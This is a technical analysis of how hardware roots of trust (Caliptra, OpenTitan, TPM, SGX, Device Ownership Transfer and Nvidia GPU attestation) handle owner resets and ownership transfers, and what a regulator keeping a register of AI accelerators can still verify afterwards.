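With the smaller slots, an owner worried about a well-funded attacker might fill several at once, which would leave fewer for later owners.

Nobody can reuse a slot by burning more fuses in it, even if that group of fuses isn't locked. OpenTitan's *Programmer's Guide* explains that the one-time memory in its chips stores check bits beside the data to correct errors. A second write to the same location can leave the data and the check bits inconsistent, which may make the whole device unusable.

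All of a chip's owners share the same supply of field entropy slots. CHIPS Alliance does not generally expect a second-hand buyer to have every slot free, or even one, and describes field entropy as mainly a feature for people who buy new parts. A chip with no free slots still works with its existing LDevID. The seller cannot sign with that key, because the private half has never left the chip. But the chip still derives the same keys as it did for the seller, so encrypted data that the seller left behind might be readable. OpenTitan instead stores the owner secret in flash, where the chip can replace it at each sale.

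The 2.1 ROM has a command that erases a used slot by burning every fuse in it. CHIPS Alliance lists ownership transfer as a typical use of this command. After the erasure, the chip would derive a new LDevID and permanently lose the old one. An erased slot contains only ones, which aren't secret, so it adds no protection against someone who has stolen the fused secret. The same command can also destroy the fused secret itself, and with it the chip's identity, depending only on which bits the sender sets. A chipmaker that wanted to let owners erase only their own slots would have to check those bits before passing the command on.

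#### Which identity to register

Caliptra's owners and a regulator would have reason to rely on different keys. CHIPS Alliance advises an owner to write field entropy in a controlled setting when a new chip arrives, record the resulting LDevID, and from then on accept only keys that chain back to it. This guards against a thief who copied the fused secret before delivery and could use the IDevID key to certify false LDevIDs. For the same reason, CHIPS Alliance tells owners to repeat the arrival procedure before accepting a replacement LDevID, rather than rely on the IDevID's signature alone.

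A regulator needs a registry entry that stays valid when a chip is sold, so it must register the IDevID. The regulator then loses the protection that field entropy gives the owner. It could also record the current LDevID and require owners to report each change. Because the chip has so few field entropy slots, an honest owner would have few changes to report.

### Conditions for separation

The identity key must not depend on the owner secret or anything else that an owner reset can erase. OpenTitan's main formulas meet this requirement, but generating the key pair from the Creator's seed also takes at least 384 bits of random data that the factory stores in flash. The diversification key is in flash too. Wiping all of the flash would therefore destroy the Creator Identity, even though it doesn't depend on any owner secret. A reset routine must erase the owner's part of the flash but preserve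 the manufacturer's part.

The identity key must certify each new owner key. Otherwise, the reports a chip signs after a reset can't be linked to the chip in the register. OpenTitan also lets owners certify the Owner Identity with their own certificate authority instead, which is convenient for a company managing its own machines. A regulator who doesn't trust the owner should require the certificate chain that runs through the Creator Identity.

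Owner code must also be unable to use the identity key directly, even if it can't read the key. If owner code could submit any message to be signed with the identity key, it could have it sign a certificate for a key on a laptop. Caliptra's read-only code prevents this by filling in a fixed certificate template with the public key it has just derived.

A chip that meets all these conditions protects its identity key, but an owner may still be able to copy the owner key. In OpenTitan, the bootloader handles the Owner Identity private key, and the owner writes the bootloader. A dishonest owner could sign a bootloader that exports the key, then use the key elsewhere with its genuine certificate, which has no expiry date. A later reset would give the chip a new Owner Identity without invalidating the old certificate. The certificate records the bootloader's version and binding tag, but its standard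 fields don't include a hash of the bootloader's code, which might expose the alteration.

Caliptra protects better against this. Its read-only code erases the LDevID private key before any firmware runs. The firmware that holds the keys further down the chain needs the manufacturer's signature as well as the owner's, so an owner alone cannot install a version that leaks them. OpenTitan's arrangement suits an owner who wants to verify its own machines, but a regulator checking an owner it does not trust would need the signing key to be inaccessible to any code that the owner alone controls.

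## What owner resets and ownership transfers erase

A seller erases its secrets by running whatever reset procedure the hardware offers, and designs differ in what that procedure destroys and who may start it. Two of the best-documented designs, the Trusted Platform Module (TPM) and Intel's SGX, are in ordinary servers, beside the accelerators rather than inside them. A TPM is a small security chip, or equivalent firmware, that keeps keys for the machine. OpenTitan and the Device Ownership Transfer specification (DOT) describe how a chip's own root of trust passes from one owner to the next. Hillier and Zhang, two Nvidia engineers, wrote DOT for the Open Compute Project, an industry group that publishes shared designs for data-centre hardware.

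| Operation | Who may authorise it | What is lost | What survives | Same device identity afterwards? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPM: clear | Holder of the owner's lockout password, or the machine's firmware | The owner's keys and storage; the clock and restart counts return to zero | The seed for the identity keys; storage that the firmware defined | Yes |
| TPM: replace the endorsement seed | The machine's firmware | The identity keys; their certificates become useless | The owner's storage seed | No |
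| SGX: change the owner epoch | Whoever controls the firmware settings | Access to the old owner's sealed data | Fused keys and provisioning keys | Yes |
| SGX: factory reset of a multi-processor server | Whoever controls the firmware settings | Shared platform keys, sealed data, the server's registration | Each processor's fused keys | Not for the server, but each processor keeps its own |
| OpenTitan: ownership transfer | The current owner unlocks; the current owner or the manufacturer endorses the next one | The owner's flash, the Owner root secret, the old owner's authority | The Creator Identity | Yes, with a new Owner Identity |
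| DOT: unlock and restart | Holder of the owner's locking key | The owner's two public keys and its minimum firmware version | Anything else stored on the device | Left to the chip's design; yes in Caliptra |
| DOT: override | The manufacturer | The same | The same | The same |

### TPM: clearing the owner or replacing the identity

A TPM derives its long-lived keys from seeds, which are large random values that never leave it. The Trusted Computing Group's *Trusted Platform Module Library Part 1* (2019) assigns each seed to a different authority. The storage seed belongs to the owner, and the keys that protect the owner's data depend on it. The endorsement seed produces the TPM's identity keys, called endorsement keys. The platform seed is for the machine's firmware.

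The same seed and key parameters always give the same endorsement key. A manufacturer can therefore have the TPM compute the key in the factory, certify the public half and ship the TPM without the key pair. The owner recreates the pair when needed. Because the resulting identity belongs to the TPM, it can help to identify a server, but not the accelerators plugged into it.

Unlike OpenTitan and Caliptra, a TPM has independent seeds for its identity keys and its owner's keys, so an owner reset can replace the owner seed without changing the identity seed.

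#### What a clear removes

The TPM2_Clear command performs an owner reset. According to the Trusted Computing Group's *Trusted Platform Module 2.0 Library Part 3* (2025), it replaces the storage seed with a new random value, deletes the storage areas that the owner defined, and empties the owner's passwords. Keys that the seller created under the old storage seed are permanently lost. The reset does not change the endorsement seed, so a buyer who enters the original parameters gets the same endorsement key, and the manufacturer's certificate still matches it.

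A clear removes some keys on the identity side. An owner can create ordinary keys beneath the endorsement keys, and these come from the TPM's random number generator, not from the seed. The Trusted Computing Group regards them as belonging to a particular owner, and nobody can use them after a clear. If the attestation key was one of them, the buyer has to create another and get it certified, even though the endorsement key has not changed.

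Clearing the TPM requires either lockout authorisation or platform authorisation, and the owner's ordinary password is not enough. Lockout authorisation is a separate password or policy that the owner sets, and it can also release the TPM after too many wrong guesses. Platform authorisation belongs to the machine's firmware, so a buyer whose seller forgot to clear the TPM can usually do it from the firmware's setup menu, without the seller's help. An owner worried about accidental or malicious clears can disable the clear command with lockout authorisation, but only platform authorisation can enable it again.

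#### The clock and the counters

A clear also resets to zero three values that the TPM includes in its signed reports. The first, Clock, counts milliseconds. Software can move it forward, but can move it back only through a clear. The second, resetCount, goes up each time the TPM starts with none of its previous working state. The third, restartCount, counts milder interruptions, such as waking from suspension, and returns to zero at every full restart. Reference code from the Trusted Computing Group (2014) resets these three values and an audit counter.

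The two restart counts are meant to expose interruptions. Suppose a server attests to approved software, restarts into unapproved software to carry out a transaction, then restarts again and attests to the approved software. Both reports look correct, but resetCount has gone from 41 to 43. A clear resets the count, so later readings can't be compared with earlier ones. The count doesn't have to stay low afterward, because anyone who can restart the machine can raise it, and anyone with the owner's password can move Clock forward.

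The Trusted Computing Group considers it harmless for a clear to reset the TPM's clock to zero if the key that signed time stamps for the old owner existed only in that TPM. The clear also makes that key unusable, so nobody can use it to sign new events with false early times. The exception is anything that survives the change of owner, such as a storage area defined by the firmware. If a licence in that area was valid until the clock reached a certain value, a clear would make it valid again.

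Monotonic counters have better protection. A clear deletes any 64-bit counter that the owner defined in the TPM's storage, but not those that the firmware defined. However, the TPM stores the highest value that any deleted counter reached, and a new counter starts above that. If the highest was 5,000, the new counter's first reading is at least 5,001. The seller therefore cannot replace a deleted counter with one that shows a lower value.

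#### Replacing the endorsement seed

A different command, TPM2_ChangeEPS, replaces the endorsement seed. All the old endorsement keys disappear, and the manufacturer's certificates do not cover the new ones. The Trusted Computing Group warns users to treat the command "with extreme caution".

Only platform authorisation permits giving the TPM a new identity, so the identity is safe from the owner only if the owner cannot get that authorisation. The platform password is empty after every full restart, and the firmware is supposed to set a new one that nobody can guess. The manual page for *tpm2_changeeps*, a command in the open-source tpm2-tools set, gives an example for a machine where the password is still empty. Anyone with administrator access to such a machine could change its TPM's identity with a one-word command. A cloud company that wrote its own server firmware would control the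 platform password anyway.

Not every TPM has to offer the command. A public review draft of the Trusted Computing Group's *TCG EK Credential Profile for TPM Family 2.0* (2024) leaves the decision to the specifications for particular kinds of machine. The draft notes that a refurbisher may want the command to erase old identities, and that a severe firmware flaw may make it necessary to abandon every key associated with the old version. For servers, network equipment and other devices without a personal user, however, it requires a permanent seed, because the device's identity depends on the endorsement key. The manufacturer can block the command by switching off platform authorisation, or require someone to be physically present at the machine to use it.

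If the seed does change, the firmware can preserve a link between the old and new identities. The TPM allows keys from the platform seed and the endorsement seed to certify each other, so a platform key linked to the old endorsement key can certify the new one. A register could follow that chain only if the firmware had created it.

The draft also describes optional "firmware-limited" endorsement keys, which change whenever the TPM's firmware does. They help restore trust after a flaw, but they don't suit a permanent register. The same is true of an OpenTitan identity that depends on a hash of the ROM extension.

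### SGX: the owner epoch and the factory reset

SGX handles changes of owner with a 128-bit value called the owner epoch, which the system firmware loads into the processor at start-up. The processor combines it with fused keys to derive the keys that seal SGX programs' data. When a new owner sets a new epoch, the sealing keys change and the old owner's sealed data becomes unreadable. The fused keys don't change, so anyone who restored the old epoch on the same processor would get the old sealing keys back. A seller who wants the loss to be permanent must destroy every copy of the old epoch.

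According to Intel's developer manual, the processor uses the current epoch to derive a sealing key, but uses zero instead when it derives either of the two provisioning keys, through which Intel recognises the processor. Changing the epoch therefore makes the owner's existing sealed data inaccessible without changing the processor's identity. Early texts conflicted on whether the epoch was also used to derive the provisioning keys.

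A server with several processors needs a further set of keys. An SGX program may run on any of the processors and must get the same keys on all of them. Each processor has different fused secrets, so when the server first starts, the processors establish random platform keys that they all share. The firmware keeps these keys in flash memory, encrypted so that only those processors can read them. The server also produces a manifest in which the processors authenticate the shared keys, and the owner sends it to Intel's registration service. Once Intel confirms that the processors are genuine, it can certify keys for the server's attestation.

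An SGX factory reset discards the shared keys and has the processors generate new ones. The owner can start it from the firmware settings. All data sealed under the old keys is lost, and the old certificates no longer match the server. Someone has to register the server with Intel again before it can attest.

The SGX factory reset is the clearest case among these designs of an owner reset that changes an identity. The TPM's seed replacement has a similar effect, but it needs platform authorisation, and the Trusted Computing Group's draft rules it out for servers. After an SGX factory reset, the server still contains the same processors, and Intel can recognise them from the new manifest. A regulator whose register listed only the server's platform keys would not recognise the server. It would have to register the individual processors as well, or receive a copy of each new registration from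 Intel.

### OpenTitan: unlock, endorse, erase

In the specification, OpenTitan's *Ownership Transfer*, a chip is either locked to an owner or unlocked and ready for the next one. A sale proceeds as follows:

1. The seller deletes its secrets and signs an unlock command. The command includes a random number that the chip generated when the seller took ownership, so a command recorded from another chip or a previous owner doesn't work.
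2. The chip restarts. Its ROM extension, the start-up code that the manufacturer signs, checks the command and marks the chip as unlocked. From then on the chip no longer derives the seller's keys, and its attestation says that it is unlocked.
3. The buyer creates three key pairs: one to sign boot code, one to unlock the chip later, and one to endorse the next owner. The seller signs the three public keys. The manufacturer can do this instead.
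4. The chip restarts with the signed keys. The ROM extension checks the signature, erases the owner's part of the flash, replaces the Owner root secret with a new random value, and stores the buyer's keys in a spare slot.
5. The chip tries to start the buyer's code. If the code's signature is valid, the chip disables the seller's keys and locks itself to the buyer.

The seller's public keys remain on the chip until the last step, in case the buyer's keys are faulty or someone tampered with them in transit. This lets the transfer restart after a failure, but does not restore the seller's old secrets.

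The mandatory erasure happens in step 4, when the chip may already be in the buyer's building. The seller can erase the flash earlier by setting a flag in the unlock command. Without the flag, data encrypted under the seller's hardware keys is still protected in transit, because the chip won't derive those keys while it is unlocked. Any data the seller left unencrypted is unprotected.

By design, the manufacturer can endorse a new owner for a chip that is already unlocked, but it can't unlock a chip that has an owner. If a cloud company went bankrupt and its liquidators couldn't find the unlock key, neither they nor the manufacturer could use this procedure to transfer the chips. A manufacturer can also sell a version whose owner is fixed from the start, with transfers disabled.

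The chip gives each new owner a number one higher than the last owner's. OpenTitan is also considering cryptographically linking each owner's record to the previous one, which would amount to a chain of custody inside the chip. Such a history would interest a regulator, but only the chip's start-up code has the key that protects these records, so an outsider would need the chip to report them in some signed form.

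#### How the firmware's draft differs

OpenTitan also has a draft description of its firmware's transfer procedure. It differs from the specification in several ways, including having five states instead of two. A locked chip accepts no changes of owner. Its owner can unlock it into one of three other states, which allow a change of settings only, transfer to one named buyer, or transfer to anyone. In the fifth state, the chip has lost its owner and cannot accept another unless the manufacturer intervenes.

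A seller can unlock the chip for anyone without knowing the buyer's keys, but then whoever gets hold of the chip next can claim it. Owners can also restrict their unlock key so that it can authorise changes to settings but not a change of owner, which limits the damage if the key leaks.

The draft is less clear about erasure. It says that completing a transfer erases the half of the flash that held the previous owner's firmware, but it marks the command's field for erasing the previous owner's flash as unimplemented. It also doesn't list a new Owner root secret among the results of a completed transfer, so a second-hand buyer should check whether the chip's firmware replaces the old secret. The seller can avoid depending on this by destroying its data before unlocking the chip.

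### Device Ownership Transfer: the four states

DOT deals with control over firmware. A data-centre company wants its devices to run only firmware it has approved, so it installs its own public key in each device's root of trust. If the manufacturer also signs the firmware, the device requires both signatures.

Hillier and Zhang give the owner two keys. The device uses the code authentication key to check the owner's signature on firmware. The locking authorisation key controls who may change or remove the code authentication key. The device holds only the public half of each, so removing these public keys ends the owner's control over the firmware but doesn't destroy any secret or make any data unreadable. A seller with encrypted data on the device has to deal with that data separately.

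The device is always in one of four states:

| State | Owner keys in the device | Effect of a power reset | How to leave the state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uninitialised | None | None | Install either key |
| Volatile | Code authentication key, in temporary storage | The device becomes uninitialised | Restart, or lock the key in place |
| Locked | Both, in permanent storage | None | Sign an unlock request |
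| Disabled | Locking authorisation key only | None | Sign an unlock request |

The volatile state suits a company that can reinstall its key at every start and use attestation to check that the right key is there. The locked state is for owners who want to keep control after a loss of power, for instance because they are shipping systems to places they don't trust. The disabled state is for an owner who is content with the manufacturer's signature alone but wants to stop anyone else from taking ownership.

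To sell a locked device, the owner requests a challenge from it, signs the challenge with the private half of the locking key, and sends back the signature. The device then erases the locking key and moves the code authentication key to temporary storage, where a power reset erases it. After the reset, the device is uninitialised and relies on the manufacturer's keys to check its firmware. The owner can do all this before finding a buyer.

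The owner decides in advance whether the challenge is a random number, an identifier unique to the device, or a fixed value. With a fixed value, one signature could unlock every device the owner locked with the same key and value. That would save work when clearing out a data centre, but a thief who obtained the signature could also unlock all of those devices.

Different parties can also hold the two keys. In an arrangement that Hillier and Zhang describe as still under discussion, a cloud customer would hold the code authentication key and the cloud company would hold the locking key. The customer could then check that only agreed firmware runs on the machine it rents, and the company could take the machine back when the rental ended.

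#### Trust on first use

No step of this procedure verifies the next owner. An uninitialised device accepts the first key that anyone installs, an approach called trust on first use. Hillier and Zhang chose it because requiring each owner to authorise the next would heavily burden companies with very large numbers of devices, especially when they first install or retire them.

Someone who intercepted a shipment could lock the devices to their own keys before the buyer did, and the buyer's firmware would then not start. If the devices did not also require the manufacturer's signature, the attacker could install their own firmware. A malicious tenant on a shared server might attempt the same. To expose such cases, the specification recommends that attestation reports include the device's ownership state and measurements of both owner keys. A buyer can check the measurements against its own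 keys before using the device.

#### The manufacturer's override

A device can also become locked because its owner made a mistake or lost the private key. Hillier and Zhang therefore give the manufacturer an override for returns and repairs that does not require the owner's consent. The device issues a random challenge, the manufacturer signs it, and the device checks the signature with a manufacturer's public key built into its root of trust. The device then removes the owner's keys and returns to the uninitialised state.

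OpenTitan's specification gives the manufacturer no power to override the owner. DOT's override would recover the bankrupt company's devices, but it also lets someone else end an owner's control. Under DOT, manufacturers may, but don't have to, let an owner disable the override when installing the locking key. If that owner later loses the private key, the device may be unrecoverable.

#### Identity and the minimum firmware version

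DOT does not specify what happens to a device's identity key. That depends on the underlying root of trust. Hillier and Zhang point to Caliptra for an example implementation. Installing or removing the two DOT keys should not affect Caliptra's permanent identity, which doesn't depend on the owner.

The specification, however, resets the minimum firmware version, which an overseer may rely on. Firmware carries a security version number, and a device refuses any firmware whose number is below the minimum. Hillier and Zhang treat this minimum as the owner's property. It must return to the manufacturer's baseline when ownership changes, so that new owners can set their own policies and the manufacturer receives returned devices in a uniform state.

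Suppose the baseline is 3, and version 5 has a flaw that lets an attacker falsify the usage figures in a chip's reports. Version 6 fixes the flaw, and the seller has set the minimum to 6. After the transfer the minimum is 3 again, and the buyer can install version 5 with the manufacturer's genuine signature. The owner could also do this without selling the chip, by unlocking it, restarting it and claiming it again as the first user. OpenTitan's draft also lets owners set a minimum version, but that minimum applies to the bootloader that the owner signs.

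If the chip uses Caliptra, the regulator can reject any report signed under version 5. But the owner could run version 5 between checks and go back to version 6 before the next one. To stop the chip from running version 5 at all, the manufacturer would have to raise the baseline to 6 or give the chip a separate minimum that no transfer resets.

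## How an accelerator proves which chip it is

The designers of OpenTitan and Caliptra publish their work, but the H100 in the regulator's register runs firmware that Nvidia keeps mostly secret. Nvidia described the main steps of its attestation in a 2023 white paper, and *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (Gu, Stephen and colleagues, 2025) reconstructed many of the details. The researchers, from IBM and Ohio State University, modified the open-source part of Nvidia's driver to record its exchanges with an H100. They could not observe the firmware inside the GPU, so for that part they relied on Nvidia's patents and talks, and they labelled some of their conclusions as speculation. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026) updated the account.

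Nvidia built this attestation for a feature called confidential computing. A company that rents a GPU in someone else's data centre may not want the operator to see its data. In confidential-computing mode, the GPU exchanges only encrypted data with a protected virtual machine on the server's processor, and it blocks the rest of the server from most of the GPU's memory. Before sending any data, the company wants proof that the GPU is genuine and that the mode is on. A regulator could ask for the same proof for a different purpose.

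### From the fuses to the attestation key

Nvidia burns a private identity key for a 384-bit elliptic-curve signature scheme into the fuses of each H100. It keeps the public key and says it destroys all copies of the private key during manufacture. This wording suggests that copies existed outside the chip for a time, so outsiders must trust that Nvidia destroyed them, as with Intel's root seal key.

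Several small processors inside the GPU handle security. Gu and colleagues interpret Nvidia's patents to mean that only one of them, SEC2, can access the identity key, and that SEC2 is also responsible for attestation reports. In a 2023 talk, however, Nvidia said that another processor, the Foundation Security Processor, was responsible for the reports. Gu and colleagues could not determine which is right, but they consider the difference harmless because both processors are in the trusted part of the chip.

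A regulator would mainly want to know whose code runs on these processors. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) states that the GPU runs only firmware that Nvidia has signed, and that the hardware prevents changes to that firmware between loading and the next reset. The owner of an OpenTitan chip can sign a bootloader that leaks the chip's owner key, but an H100's owner could do something similar only if Nvidia's own firmware had a flaw.

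The GPU signs its reports with a separate attestation key, which it generates at every full chip reset and certifies with the identity key. Nvidia describes the generation as deterministic, meaning that the same inputs always give the same key. There are conflicting accounts of what those inputs are. In their 2025 paper, Gu and colleagues wrote that the GPU derives the key from measurements of security fuses that Nvidia set at the factory. In the 2026 version, Gu and colleagues instead have the GPU mix its fused secret with measurements of its firmware. In simplified form:

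attestation key = key pair from KDF(fused secret, firmware measurements)

If this formula is right, a firmware update can change the attestation key, as in DICE. If the key depends only on the fuses, it stays the same. Nvidia's *GPU Claims*, which lists the results its verifier returns, includes a check that a firmware identifier in the certificate matches the one in the report. This check fits the 2026 account better. The regulator doesn't need to resolve this, because its register should list the identity key, which stays the same under either account.

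### Five certificates and a revocation check

A verifier needs a chain of five certificates to connect an H100's report to Nvidia's root key:

| Certificate | Where the verifier gets it | Its place in the chain |
|---|---|---|
| Attestation | The GPU | Contains the public key that checks the report |
| Device identity | The GPU | Contains this chip's public identity key, which checks the attestation certificate |
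| Provisioner | Nvidia's driver | Belongs to the authority that signed the device identity certificate |
| Model | Nvidia's driver | Links the provisioner to the root |
| Root | Nvidia's driver, but the verifier substitutes its own copy | Signs itself and serves as the starting point for trust |

The driver runs on the operator's server, so a dishonest operator could modify it to supply a false root certificate and a matching false chain. The verifier therefore discards the driver's root certificate and uses a copy it already has. The driver can safely supply the provisioner and model certificates, because any substitute would fail the signature check against the genuine root.

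The device identity certificate is also available from Nvidia's Device Identity Service, which Nvidia describes as publicly accessible. The service can look up each GPU's certificate using an identifier embedded in the GPU. An operator therefore can't make an H100 unidentifiable just by losing or withholding the certificate.

The verifier queries another Nvidia service to check whether Nvidia has revoked any of the certificates. Each reply is signed and includes its own nonce, so nobody can pass off an old "still valid" reply as new. Nvidia can also put a certificate on hold, in which case its verifier adds a warning to the result. A site without an internet connection can verify reports locally, but Nvidia warns that the revocation data used there may be out of date. A regulator relying on a local check could therefore accept a chip whose certificate Nvidia had revoked the week before.

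### The report and Nvidia's reference values

Nvidia's attestation software normally generates a nonce of at least 128 bits and passes it to the GPU. A regulator should generate the nonce itself, because an operator who chose it could replay a reply saved when the GPU was in good order. Nvidia's remote verification service stores each nonce for 24 hours and rejects a second request with the same nonce for the same device. However, each running copy of the service keeps a separate list, so the regulator should keep a record of the nonces it has issued.

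Besides the nonce, the GPU's signed report has 64 measurement records. Each contains a measurement type, a size, and a hash of one component, such as a piece of firmware or part of the configuration. Another block of data gives the driver and firmware versions.

Nvidia publishes the known-good values for these records in signed files called reference integrity manifests. One covers the driver and another covers the VBIOS, the GPU's start-up firmware. The verifier uses the version data in the report to find the right two files and checks their signatures through a separate certificate chain. It then compares each measurement with the permitted values. It also confirms that the two files don't both define a value for the same record.

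According to Gu and colleagues, a single mismatch is enough for the verifier to conclude that the GPU is not in the expected state. Nvidia's remote service adds a policy step that lets a verifier accept the GPU anyway if it already knows the reason for the mismatch. A data-centre company might use this step to accept a harmless difference in its own machines, but a regulator would want to set the policy itself.

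The service returns a signed token that contains the overall result, the status of the certificates, and whether the nonce matched, secure boot was on and anyone had enabled debugging. The token also contains the GPU's model and a device identifier, but Nvidia's list of fields doesn't include the public identity key. A regulator that indexes its register by public key would therefore need either the device identity certificate along with the token or a reliable record of which identifier belongs to which key.

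A regulator could run its own verifier but would still depend on Nvidia for the reference values and revocation status. Using another company's verification service doesn't necessarily reduce this dependence. Intel's Trust Authority, for example, checks the evidence from the server's processor but sends the GPU's evidence to Nvidia's service.

In confidential-computing mode, the GPU won't run a customer's programs until someone sets it to a "ready" state. The user, or the software that manages the machines, has to do this with a separate command after checking the attestation result, because Nvidia's attestation toolkit doesn't do it automatically. This protects customers from sending data to a GPU they haven't checked, but it doesn't let a regulator stop a chip that fails attestation, because the regulator doesn't control the command.

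### Who can change what in an Nvidia GPU

The GPU's state ranges from a key that nobody can change to keys that last for only one session:

| State | Who can change it | Effect of a reset | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity key, in fuses | Nobody after manufacture | None | Nvidia |
| Confidential-computing setting, in memory attached to the GPU | Whoever administers the server | A new setting takes effect | Nvidia; Gu and colleagues give the location, from patents |
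| Firmware | The administrator, but only to versions that Nvidia has signed | The GPU checks the firmware and loads it again | Nertney and Mandakolathur |
| Attestation key | Nobody directly, though new firmware may change it | A full chip reset generates it again | Nvidia; Gu and colleagues on the firmware |
| Session keys | The driver and the GPU, which negotiate them | Destroyed | Nertney and Mandakolathur |

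The administrator can change the confidential-computing setting from the server or through its management controller, a small separate computer for remote maintenance. Either way, the GPU has to reset before the change takes effect. During this reset, the GPU locks its memory until the firmware has wiped that memory. Otherwise, someone could switch the mode off and read the last customer's data.

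Nvidia distributes the firmware for one of the GPU's control processors with the driver installed on the server, and the GPU checks Nvidia's signature before running it. The administrator can therefore change this part of the firmware by installing a different driver. Going back to an old version isn't always possible. Nvidia's *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix* states that Hopper systems (the GPU generation that includes the H100) using confidential computing with firmware package 1.8.0 or later cannot return to 1.7.1 or earlier, at least not with Nvidia's support. Such a limit would help a regulator if the GPU itself enforced it and if, unlike the minimum version in DOT, a change of owner couldn't lower it.

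The session keys protect traffic between the GPU and the virtual machine. The driver and the GPU establish a shared secret and derive further keys from it. Gu and colleagues listed 44 of these derived keys on the H100, for different channels and directions. Closing the virtual machine, resetting the GPU or unloading the driver destroys the keys. After the driver is unloaded, the GPU must be reset before it can start another session. Nvidia therefore tells developers to run a background program that keeps the driver loaded.

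None of this is a lasting secret that belongs to the owner. Nvidia's two white papers don't describe anything in the GPU like OpenTitan's Owner root secret or Caliptra's field entropy, although they don't rule it out. Much of the GPU's internal storage has no public description. Gu and colleagues read all 4.2 million positions in the H100's main register space from the server. With confidential computing on, 99.78% of them returned zero, but 1,042 returned other values, and the researchers asked Nvidia to explain what those registers do.

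As far as is publicly known, the seller in the example has very little to erase from the H100 itself. A reset destroys the session keys and, in confidential-computing mode, clears the memory, while the identity key stays the same. The seller's longer-lived secrets are more likely to be elsewhere in the server, such as on its disks or in its TPM. For this chip, the seller's reset hardly conflicts with the regulator's register. The confidential-computing setting is a bigger problem for the regulator, because the buyer can switch it off.

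### Attestation outside confidential-computing mode

Nvidia's public documents together indicate that Blackwell and Vera Rubin, the two generations after Hopper, can attest outside confidential-computing mode and that Hopper cannot, though no single document states this. A late-2024 answer on Nvidia's developer forum, in the thread *About SPDM and Attestation on NVIDIA GPUs apart from the H100 CC?*, described attestation as "effectively just Hopper". Nvidia had tried an earlier version on Ampere, the generation that includes the A100, as a proof of concept. Nvidia also once listed a GPU connected to a confidential virtual machine as a prerequisite for its attestation toolkit.

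Version 1.1.1 of the toolkit has separate requirements for attestation without confidential computing. These specify "a supported NVIDIA GPU" but don't list the generations. The best evidence of which generations qualify comes from Fleet Intelligence, a monitoring service that uses the toolkit. Nvidia supports all three generations in this service but offers attestation only on Blackwell and Vera Rubin.

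In confidential-computing mode, attestation differs less between chip generations. Nvidia's *Blackwell Single GPU Attestation Example* gives the same procedure for a single Blackwell GPU as for a Hopper one, with the same software and the same form of result.

To check the H100 after its sale, the regulator would therefore probably have to require the buyer to use confidential-computing mode. This mode needs an Intel or AMD server processor with matching protection, and it slows some work. According to Nvidia's 2023 white paper, it limits transfers between the processor and GPU to about 4 gigabytes a second, because the processor has to encrypt the data. The GPU still calculates and accesses its own memory at full speed, so a program that does a lot of arithmetic on each piece of data slows down little.

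The buyer could instead turn the mode on just for the check. But turning it on or off requires a reset, which would interrupt the GPU's work. Once the mode was off again, the regulator would know that the registered chip had responded, but would have no evidence of what firmware it ran for the rest of the month. With Blackwell GPUs, the regulator could ask for reports during ordinary operation.

### Certificate slots on Nvidia's networking chips

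Nvidia already sells networking chips that can hold both a factory certificate chain and customers' own chains. These chips sit beside GPUs in data centres and communicate with a verifier through the Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM), an industry standard for exchanging certificates and measurements. SPDM gives each certificate chain a numbered slot, and a verifier can request a chain by its slot number.

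Nvidia's *BlueField-3 Certificates* describes the arrangement on BlueField-3, a network card with its own processors. The factory chain is in slot 0 and has six certificates, labelled L1 to L6:

- L1 to L3 come with the device's firmware image.
- L4 goes into write-protected memory during production.
- The chip creates L5 and L6 at each start and holds them in temporary memory. L5 includes a hash of the hardware configuration and the first changeable firmware, and L6 includes a hash of the firmware that runs afterwards.

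The private key that matches L6 signs the chip's measurements. Customers can install their own certificate chains in other slots. Nvidia's *ConnectX-9 Certificates* describes the same arrangement for a newer network adapter. The older ConnectX-7 and ConnectX-8 also have a factory chain in slot 0 and space for customers' chains.

A cloud company could use the chain in its own slot to confirm that a device belongs to its fleet. When it sold the device, it could remove that chain and leave the factory chain in slot 0. A regulator would have to insist on slot 0, because a customer's chain leads to a root key that the customer controls.

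A customer's certificate chain might certify the same identity key as the factory chain. The customer would then have its own way to recognise the device, but anyone who stole the private key could misuse both chains. If each chain had its own key, the owner's key could change at a sale while the factory key stayed the same, as with Caliptra's LDevID and IDevID.

A draft specification from the Open Compute Project allows for either case. It lets a verifier find out which identity key pairs a device has, and it lets several authorities, such as the manufacturer and the owner, issue certificates for them. Because devices have little storage, they can return just the identity certificate that an authority issued, without the intermediate certificates above it. The verifier must then get those intermediate certificates another way.

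Customers also need a safe way to install their own certificate chain. The SPDM commands that Nvidia (2025) lists for its networking chips can read certificates and request signed measurements, but none can write a certificate, so customers must use another method. CHIPS Alliance has designed a procedure for Caliptra that works over SPDM. The owner first attests the device through the manufacturer's slot, which can also be used to open a secure session. The owner then requests information about the device's identity keys and installs its own certificate chain in the owner's slot. Attesting first protects the owner from certifying a key in a counterfeit device.

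This identifies only the network card or adapter, which an operator could move to a server with different GPUs. The networking documents also don't show that Nvidia's GPUs accept customers' certificate chains. But for a register of accelerators, the slots are a working example of how a manufacturer could add an owner's identity without replacing its own.

### Other makers' accelerators

A regulator can't assume that accelerators from other companies work like Nvidia's. AMD and Google have committed to using Caliptra, but a regulator can't tell from those commitments which of their accelerators, if any, contain it. AMD's commitment covers server chips in general, and Caliptra in a server processor would identify that processor, not the AMD GPUs attached to it. Google's commitment covers chips for its own cloud, so Google might also certify their keys, in which case the regulator would need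 separate evidence from the factory.

Intel's Trust Authority can verify up to eight Nvidia GPUs in one request, but this doesn't show what identity keys Intel puts in its own accelerators. Huawei was not one of Caliptra's founders, and neither Caliptra's documents nor Nvidia's cover Huawei's Ascend accelerators. A regulator would have to find out from Intel and Huawei whether each of their chips has a permanent key, who certifies that key, and whether the chip can attest in ordinary use. It would also need each maker's root key, revocation data and reference values, because a verifier set up for Nvidia's certificates can't check another company's.

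## What an overseer can learn after a reset

Resetting the H100 changes little, because the GPU has no publicly known owner secret that lasts. For a harder case, suppose the smaller cloud company also buys an accelerator built around Caliptra. It claims the chip with its own DOT keys and burns new field entropy, and the regulator then sends the chip a nonce. From the reply, the regulator can identify the chip and learn its current state, but can learn almost nothing about what the chip did under its previous owner.

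### What the first reply establishes

The regulator starts with the IDevID certificate. Its public key matches the one in the register, and the other certificates chain back to it, so this is the registered chip. The next certificate, signed with the IDevID key, contains an LDevID key the regulator hasn't seen before, so the owner key has changed and the new one belongs to the same chip.

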